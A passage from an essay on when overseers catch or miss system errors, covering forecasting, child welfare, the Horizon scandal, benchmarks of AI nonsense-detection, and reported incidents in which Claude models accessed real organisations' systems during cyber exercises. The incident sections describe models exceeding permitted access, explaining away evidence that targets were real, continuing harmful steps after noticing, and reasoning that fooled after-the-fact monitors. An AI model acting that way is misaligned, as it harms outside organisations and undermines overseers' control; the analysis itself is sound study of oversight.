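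Large changes helped most, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large changes only when they have solid information, because managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small changes seemed intended to show that somebody was doing the job. Downward changes also did much better than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction, probably because of optimism about sales. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

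At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, while the researchers scored their figures as forecasts of the most likely level. An override can look like a mistake because the overseer and the evaluator have different aims. This matters less for the bail judges, whose aim the law sets, but it is a reason to be careful with any study that counts every departure from a system as an error.

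*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, though large downward changes again did well. The study found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. So even people whose job is to add outside knowledge may be adding mostly noise.

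### A fault in a child-welfare tool

All of these studies compare people with a system that is working normally. An out-of-model check matters most when the system has gone wrong, and an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this situation.

The county's call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be removed from home and whether somebody will report the family again. It shows the worker one score from 1 to 20, based on the higher of the two risks for the child at greatest risk. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

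For more than a year, a fault made some database queries return zero instead of the real value, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores the tool would have shown without the fault and compared them with what the workers did, in a dataset of 11,802 calls. Most of the wrong scores were close to the recalculated ones, which do not necessarily reflect the child's true risk.

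The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. However, they did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all calls shown with a flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

They reacted more strongly when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that deserved a flag whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations usually seemed justified. In the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services,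 compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

The workers apparently did all this without knowing about the fault. They had the caller's account and could look up the correct records themselves, and many had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't tell which of these helped. A worker who doubted a low score because of what the caller described was making an out-of-model plausibility check. If she doubted it because she noticed earlier reports in the database, she was rechecking information that the tool should have used.

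A more serious problem with the design is that the fault did not affect cases at random. In a follow-up with a somewhat different sample, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that a case's other features partly predicted the error in its score. They also found that, among calls with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the tool had displayed too low a score than when it had displayed the correct one. If workers had only corrected for the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The difference suggests that families with understated scores were in more danger than even the correct score indicated, so part of the large gap in the original study may reflect riskier cases rather than skill at detecting errors.

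There is even less evidence on wrongly displayed flags, as the follow-up sample contained only 41 such calls. Workers investigated them more often than similar calls without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but both suggest that workers sometimes followed a flag when they shouldn't have. This is compatible with the earlier 57%, since workers may have resisted false flags more than true ones and still followed some of them.

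Together, the two papers give fairly convincing evidence that workers did not simply follow the system's output, but weaker evidence that they could tell a wrong score from a right one.

### A field experiment in child protection

A randomised trial avoids the problem of a non-random fault. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes one in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of households, they could consult a risk score based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The score did not use the current allegation, which the team had just read.

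Over the following months, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, a result that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them.

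The teams got better at choosing among children for reasons other than the score. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those the control teams passed over. In the discussion notes, teams with a score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family, which may explain the improvement. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the current report.

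This is the best evidence so far that people with separate information can work well with an algorithm. But the trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it didn't directly test whether people improve on the score. The law did not allow a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the score did better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

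### Following a system that is wrong

Fildes and Goodwin retell a story about a Nobel laureate who published a theory to explain an oddity in an economic graph. The oddity turned out to be an arithmetic error. People who are good at inventing explanations can talk themselves into believing a wrong output as well as into overriding a system.

Psychologists divide automation bias, which Petrov expected of his colleagues, into two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a bad recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

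*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task that included monitoring gauges. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. This gap directly measures the aid's effect on vigilance. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students were not pilots and faced no real danger, so the percentages may not carry over to a real cockpit.

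Experts also defer to wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the evidence against a wrong suggestion in the image itself.

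### The Horizon scandal

Each person in these experiments could have caught the error by looking more closely at one case, but at the British Post Office the clearest sign of error appeared only when somebody looked at many cases together.

From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, into its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Faults in the software sometimes created shortfalls when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions, or nearly one a week.

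Any one of those cases was believable, since people who handle cash do sometimes steal it. But for all of them to be true, hundreds of shopkeepers, many with long and clean records, would have had to turn to crime at about the time their branches received new software. The wave of cases could have meant that Horizon was at fault, or that better accounts had exposed thefts that previously went unnoticed. It was a strong reason to look for evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

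Such evidence existed. Many sub-postmasters had repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline to report missing money, which thieves don't usually do. Stolen money also tends to turn up somewhere, but the Post Office's own investigator reported finding no evidence of theft by Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

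Several things kept people from seeing the pattern. Sub-postmasters told the public inquiry that the helpline had assured them nobody else was having trouble, so each knew of only one case. The criminal courts also tried the cases one at a time, and English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants therefore had to find the fault themselves, without access to the system's internal records.

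Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the Horizon inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report (2025) that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Even so, he wrote, the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some people may honestly have believed the computer, but automation bias is too generous an explanation for those who had reason to doubt it and a motive to protect the institution.

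### The strike on a school in Minab

Much less is known about the bombing of a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). US forces were using Maven, a targeting system with AI features from the software company Palantir, to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

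The cause of the strike is unconfirmed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

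Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether this was automation bias. The allegations describe different failures, and a human decision at the end would not prevent all of them. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who checked the target against the same old file would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have needed a recent photograph or a colleague who knew the town. If somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, the information was available but did not reach or persuade the person who could stop the strike.

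A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, so a serious check of every target would take many reviewers. Many people may have been reviewing targets in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

### Conditions that help

The most important condition is that the overseer has information the system lacks. Without it, Recht's argument applies and the overseer can at best match a good rule. The workers in the Colorado trial had such information partly because the agency deliberately kept the algorithm's inputs narrow. Grimon and Mills think this reminded the workers that their own expertise still mattered. Withholding data may make a system less accurate, so it makes sense only where people will keep making the decision and are good at using what they know, which the bail judges mostly were not.

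Time probably helps as well. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complicated tasks to over-reliance on automated advice, and the Allegheny workers had time to look up a family's records. In Colorado, nearly all the reduction in harm came from cases that the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But difficult cases also tend to take longer to discuss, so the trial can't show that the extra time itself reduced harm.

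Overseers also need to find out whether they were right, and many never do. A judge who jails a defendant won't learn whether that person would have come back to court. Sales forecasters learn the true figure every month, but this helps only if someone remembers why they changed the forecast. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for each change, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reasons and reviewing large errors without looking for someone to blame. This is Meehl's advice to count, and it works for routine decisions.

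Finally, the overseer needs authority to act on a doubt, and formal authority may not be enough. Workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated, yet they did so for a third of flagged calls. Bail judges in Kentucky were also free to ignore their algorithm, but the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's risk prediction stayed the same (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). This may be because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, an overseer who expects to be blamed only for overriding will override too rarely, even when she has good reasons to.

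The person with the authority to overrule a system also needs the relevant information. Sub-postmasters knew they had not taken the money but could not correct the accounts. The Post Office could have investigated the software, but it prosecuted them instead. Giving everyone more freedom to override would not work everywhere, since it would have increased misconduct in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. They suggest that the right amount of discretion depends on the judge's skill, which a court can know only if it tracks the outcomes of each judge's overrides.

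## Can AI systems notice that a scenario makes no sense?

Bail judges and sales forecasters often have information that their systems lack, and many of them use it badly. Language models are trained on text about almost everything but have no experience beyond that text, and people disagree about whether the text is enough for an out-of-model plausibility check.

Some writers on nuclear command conclude from Petrov's case that the check needs human experience or judgement. Petrov described his decision as more gut feeling than logic, and he went against a protocol that told him to rely on the computer. On this view, a machine in his place would have followed the protocol. The opposing view is that the check needs only broad knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Even if Petrov acted on a feeling, his main objection, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, is easy to state.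 He had learned in training to expect hundreds, which a language model can also learn from text.

### Evidence that would separate the two positions

Asking a language model about Petrov's alarm would prove little, because its training data almost certainly contain the story. A better test uses an absurd scenario that nobody has written about and gives the model every fact it needs. If noticing the absurdity requires experience, language models should accept such scenarios even when they can state the relevant facts. If knowledge and reasoning are enough, they should catch most of them, as the driving monitor did once it had correct descriptions of the scene.

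An AI system may also get a low score if it notices that a request is absurd but goes along with it anyway, perhaps because its developers trained it to be helpful. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the system can't make the check. A system can also get a high score by objecting to everything, so a good test includes sensible scenarios as well. Most existing tests fall short on at least one of these points.

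### A language model as a statistical critic

An analyst brings outside knowledge to a posterior predictive check by choosing the test statistic. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that is now long outdated, to make that choice.

The language model receives the statistical model's code and a description of the dataset, including what each column means. It doesn't see the data or the predictions. It proposes test statistics that might expose a false assumption and writes each one as a short program. A posterior predictive check then computes a p-value for each statistic.

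Some of the many proposals will look significant by luck, so Li and colleagues multiply each p-value by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 24 tests and a 5% threshold, the original p-value has to be below about 0.2% to count. Finally, a language model turns each result that passes into a written criticism for whoever will revise the statistical model.

Li and colleagues first tried this on artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. They made the radon level depend on uranium and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. They also added two irrelevant columns with believable names, "county" and "soil". The initial model used only uranium. Five of 20 critiques passed the filter. Four of them correctly identified that radon varied by floor. The fifth correctly reported that the model got the range of radon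 values wrong but did not identify the cause.

For comparison, a language model without the filter received the data and the predictions and had to describe what was wrong. It recommended generic ways to expand the model. A second language model that revised the model on that advice often added every available column, including the two irrelevant ones. The fifth filtered critique led to a similarly indiscriminate revision because it described a real fault without indicating how to fix it.

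The filter can only discard ideas, so the idea of checking the floor where radon was measured came from the language model. This is some evidence that broad knowledge is enough for this kind of check, but radon is a standard example in statistics teaching, and GPT-4 Turbo may have memorized it.

A second experiment relied less on a famous example. Li and colleagues generated datasets with known faults, such as more extreme values than the fitted model allowed. At any given false-alarm rate, the statistics proposed by the language model caught more of these faults than a fixed choice of mean and variance. To detect extreme values, the language model proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. When the fitted model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold.

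The critiques also helped with expert-written models of real datasets. In 82% of cases, the best revision was estimated to predict new data better than the expert's model, by more than two standard errors. Some of this improvement was possible without the data. The full method beat a critic that saw only the model's code by that margin on 53% of datasets and lost on 29%.

The language model missed that a model of mesquite bushes could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. A person glancing at the predictions would catch this, but the language model was not given any predictions. Like the driving monitors, it could check only the information it had.

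### Nonsensical questions

Li and colleagues told their language model to look for faults. An overseer seldom gets that hint, so several benchmarks test whether an AI system objects to a bad question without being asked to.

*BSBench* (2025) contains 40 impossible questions, similar to asking for the largest prime number, which does not exist. An AI system fails if it claims to have completed the task. In mid-2025, the systems' performance was "far from the perfect".

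*PhantomBench* (2026) asks AI systems about concepts that don't exist. It combines words or parts of words from real concepts into plausible new names, then discards any name that appears in a very large collection of web text. The AI system should decline to answer, but it could do so merely because it has never seen the name, without judging whether the question makes sense. Questions that misuse familiar terms are closer to a plausibility check, just as a truck carrying traffic lights is a better test of a driving monitor than an object the monitor has never seen.

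Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 consists of 100 such questions, which use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that mean nothing. One legal question, for example, concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade each answer as a clear rejection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks AI systems, described the results in early 2026.

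| AI system | Questions clearly rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version (xAI) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Developers have released several newer generations since, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. Knowledge probably doesn't explain these differences. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters to Qwen 3.5's 397 billion and presumably knows about as much, yet it rejected only a sixth as many questions. A lack of human experience doesn't explain the low scores either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also lacks it and rejected 91%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject such questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 43%, and Anthropic's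 next generation did far better.

But all 100 questions are nonsense, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. The 91% score therefore doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept an odd but sensible question.

Giving the systems more time to reason did not reliably improve their scores, and it lowered them for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a system to solve whatever problem it receives, so it spends the extra effort constructing an answer. An unsigned critique of the benchmark, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, points to answer length instead. Reasoning tended to make answers longer in models from companies other than Anthropic, and the graders marked an answer down if the objection got lost in it. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation.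 Arena's explanation could still account for much of the rest.

In one case, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning turned off dismissed a legal question, answering, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning turned on, it called the same question "magnificent" and answered it.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and complying

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring scheme around it. All three graders marked this as a complete failure. The critique argues that a system that answers this way has noticed the nonsense and chosen to be helpful, so it has not been fooled.

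To estimate how common this is, the critique includes a search of 3,242 failed answers for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". The search found them in 194 answers, or 6%. This is probably an underestimate, because the same phrases appeared in only a third of the answers that clearly rejected the question. If the search missed objections equally often among the failures, the true share would be about 18%. More than four-fifths of the failures would still show no sign that the system had noticed a problem, although a system can notice one without writing about it.

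Regrading the 194 answers as partial objections hardly changes the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average rises from 1.35 to 1.36 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. Models do sometimes notice that a scenario makes no sense and comply anyway, but on this evidence that accounts for little of the difference between companies.

A system that doesn't notice that a scenario makes no sense may need more information or better reasoning, while one that notices and complies anyway needs to be more willing to object. But the two failures can be equally harmful to the person who relies on the answer. As the critique acknowledges, a user who asks about an invented medical concept and gets a usable protocol may come away dangerously misinformed, even if the system recognised that the concept was invented.

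### Judging research proposals

An expert would recognize most nonsense questions immediately. A bad research proposal is harder to spot because each part can make sense even when the plan depends on an unlikely assumption.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each proposal is labelled with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the paper. An AI system has to judge whether the proposed method is viable before anyone spends time and computing power on it. The labels are imperfect for this purpose because the reviewers had read the finished papers and may have marked them down for faults that weren't visible in the proposals.

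*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether an AI system can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and in which the researchers had strong confidence.

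Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would get 77%. Guessing would give 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was narrowly above chance. Every other system they tested scored in the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other tasks.

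This is weaker evidence than it looks for the value of having tried ideas and watched them fail. The labels record which proposal the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the research to see which would have worked. An AI system with better judgement than the researchers could therefore, in principle, score badly. Agreement among the researchers was also poor at first, at 53% before the discussions. It was 68% for the confident scores afterwards and reached 77% only with the two-point gap.

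Fable 5 also seems to do worse when both proposals answer the same prompt. It got 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, language models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A proposal can answer the prompt perfectly and still have no chance of working. If this explains the errors, the AI systems are partly applying the wrong standard, which may be easier to correct than a lack of experience.

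AI systems do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) compared 20 AI systems with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI system designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The baseline was the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it could match the baseline score with about 43% of the computing time for experiments. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

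In Sherburn's test, a researcher who makes a false assumption can discover the mistake through the next experiment, but TASTE offers no such chance, and Petrov didn't have one either. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of research, so the comparison is only suggestive, but AI systems may already be excellent at correcting assumptions by experiment and still poor at rejecting them in advance.

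### Recognising whether a situation is real

An AI agent's instructions often describe its surroundings, for example as a simulation with no internet access. The description may be wrong, and an agent that questions it is doing an out-of-model plausibility check on its own instructions.

AI systems often suspect that a scenario is a test. This complicates research on their behaviour, because a system that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Frequent suspicion could come from skill at spotting artificial scenarios, or from a habit of treating everything as artificial. Researchers can tell which by looking at cases in which the scenario is real.

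In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude language models entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have believed these systems were part of the simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic was investigating its own product, though it published the transcript of the most serious incident and arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four.

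That incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems around it and showed it to separate copies of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether the output was real in the other 27%.

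The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies were answering a direct question while Mythos 5 was writing down whatever helped with its task. The 79% would also be more informative alongside a figure for how often the copies mistook simulated output for real. Still, Mythos 5 clearly had the knowledge to recognise much of the evidence and didn't use it, which neither of the two positions predicts. Broad knowledge was not enough, but human experience wasn't obviously what was missing, since people with a computer aid also overlook gauges they know are accurate.

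### The replica of the internet

The briefing gave Claude reason at first to doubt that the connection was real. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds after reading it are 99 to 1 against a real connection, and that each clue is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue leaves the odds at 33 to 1 against. Ten independent clues bring them to about 600 to 1 in favour. It is therefore reasonable to explain away the first clue, but not to keep doing so as the clues accumulate.

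The clues are not independent, though, if a single hypothesis can explain them all. An unreleased Anthropic research system in another of the incidents found such a hypothesis. Unlike Mythos 5, it made a serious effort to find out where it was, running tests and reasoning for about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The security certificates were genuine, which suggested the real internet, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which suggested a simulation. The system concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

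Jaynes's analysis of the telepathy experiment applies here. A perfect replica would show every sign that the real internet shows, so finding more of those signs can't distinguish the two. The answer depends on which was more likely to begin with. Configuration errors are common, while a working copy of the entire internet would be extraordinary to build for one exercise. The research system tested many details but seems never to have given enough weight to how unlikely a replica was.

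The system was also biased in how it read the details. It classed 31% of the evidence as real, while separate copies of it classed 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this part of the transcript, the system reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When questioned later, it always acknowledged at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said that the internet was real.

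### Continuing after noticing

Anthropic also measured separately what Mythos 5 noticed and what it did. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real connection more obvious. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live computer on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

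Claude Opus 4.7 noticed without any help that its target was real. It wrote that it had found a real website, and when Anthropic asked, it agreed 89% of the time that the company was real. But it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the exercise network could reach it, so Opus 4.7 made another implausible assumption, that the company was taking part.

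More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system (69% before, 67% after). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none, but in replays of the incident it raised the matter unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

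Mythos 5 may also have noticed more than it wrote. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as private, the share of answers admitting possible real-world harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence.

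### The effect of being in the middle of a task

Mythos 5's judgement seems to have worsened as the task went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and it eventually fell almost to zero.

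The transcript was too long for Mythos 5 to process at once, so a summary replaced the earlier part at two points. The acknowledgements nearly disappeared after the first summary but jumped to about 40% after the second. Losing the detailed history was therefore not enough to restore the model's judgement, and the contents of the summary may have mattered.

Reminders also wore off quickly. When a message told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three more steps of its own work followed. Anthropic suspects that the system continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it. The research system had little chance to back out. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every replay from the point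 where its original target disappeared.

These results suggest that it's better to put the question to a copy that hasn't been doing the work, although copies of one system may share other errors. The copy also needs to see the evidence directly. Anthropic found that monitors that review an agent's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

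Newer models do better on the old transcripts. When Anthropic asked about the moment just before Mythos 5's decision, Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged about 65% of the time that the systems were real, compared with at most 22% for Mythos 5. In simulated re-enactments, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in roughly 30%.

However, the re-enactments are a poor test of whether the newer systems can recognise a real situation. Before every harmful action, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 stated that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. To reveal the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as simulated, a re-enactment must be realistic enough to fool the AI system. Using real targets instead would risk repeating the harm.

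## When does a plausibility check reject the truth?

Claude Mythos 5 dismissed real computers as simulated partly because it had been briefed that it couldn't reach real ones. An overseer can likewise reject a true report if the knowledge behind the plausibility check is wrong or out of date. In two well-known scientific cases, specialists doubted a strange measurement, which turned out to be wrong in one case and right in the other.

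### Neutrinos that arrived too early

On 23 September 2011 the OPERA experiment, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass almost freely through rock, and these had come 730 km from CERN. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the team timed more than 15,000 of them, knew the distance to within 20 cm and measured the travel time to within 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, far more than the stated uncertainty could explain.

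Most physicists still thought the OPERA result was wrong, though they had no idea where the fault was. The physicist Matt Strassler (2012) writes in *OPERA* that they thought it had an extremely small chance of being right, mainly because they could hardly imagine how it could fit with the many other kinds of experiment that had confirmed relativity. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, called the result "apparently unbelievable" and said that it needed independent measurements.

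OPERA first repeated the experiment with neutrino pulses only three nanoseconds long, which made each departure time more precise. It detected about 20 neutrinos, and they seemed just as early. This ruled out imprecise departure times as the explanation, but not a clock error, because both runs used the same clock.

In December the team measured the delay between the GPS equipment above ground and the clock below, which it had not measured in this way since 2007. A laser pulse travelled down an optical fibre to a box that converted the light into a voltage, and the clock registered the pulse when the voltage reached 5 volts. The fibre was not screwed in all the way, so less light entered the box, the voltage rose more slowly, and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late. This made every neutrino seem to arrive early. The clock also drifted, which made neutrinos seem late, but not by enough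 to cancel the first error.

The team then compared its timings of cosmic-ray particles with those of LVD, another experiment in the laboratory. The comparison showed a shift of about 73 nanoseconds that began in mid-2008 and ended when someone tightened the fibre, so it had affected both neutrino runs. In March 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported a result from a third experiment, which had its own timing system. According to CERN, the speeds of all seven neutrinos that ICARUS timed were consistent with the speed of light. The final version of OPERA's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), also reports a neutrino speed consistent with that of light.

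The physicists' doubts gave OPERA a reason to keep looking for a fault but didn't help find it. Strassler points out that outsiders could suggest mistakes in the analysis but would not have thought of a badly connected fibre.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

Many accounts say that NASA missed the ozone hole because its computer discarded the evidence. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching page, says that scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim describes writing to NASA after hearing a version that blamed modern statistical methods. Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software never discarded data. He traced the myth to a colleague who had given a wrong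 answer on television.

The satellite instrument made about 50 million ozone measurements a year. The software flagged a measurement as possibly wrong if it was below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for the total ozone overhead. McPeters defended the check as reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983.

There was also a technical reason, which Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in their first-hand account, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units, and it was unreliable far outside that range. Scientists also expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade.

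NASA was processing the data almost nine months late, so it reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. The number of flags then jumped. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours and soon ruled out a fault in the satellite. The team then looked for ground measurements, but the only available data, from a station at the South Pole, showed 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet.

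In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data, which matched the satellite measurements. The team submitted a conference abstract in December. But Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, using measurements from their station at Halley Bay.

Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that NASA was flagging something like 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". The December abstract is good evidence that someone was looking at the data. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular story himself, concludes that the main problem was poor communication between separate groups.

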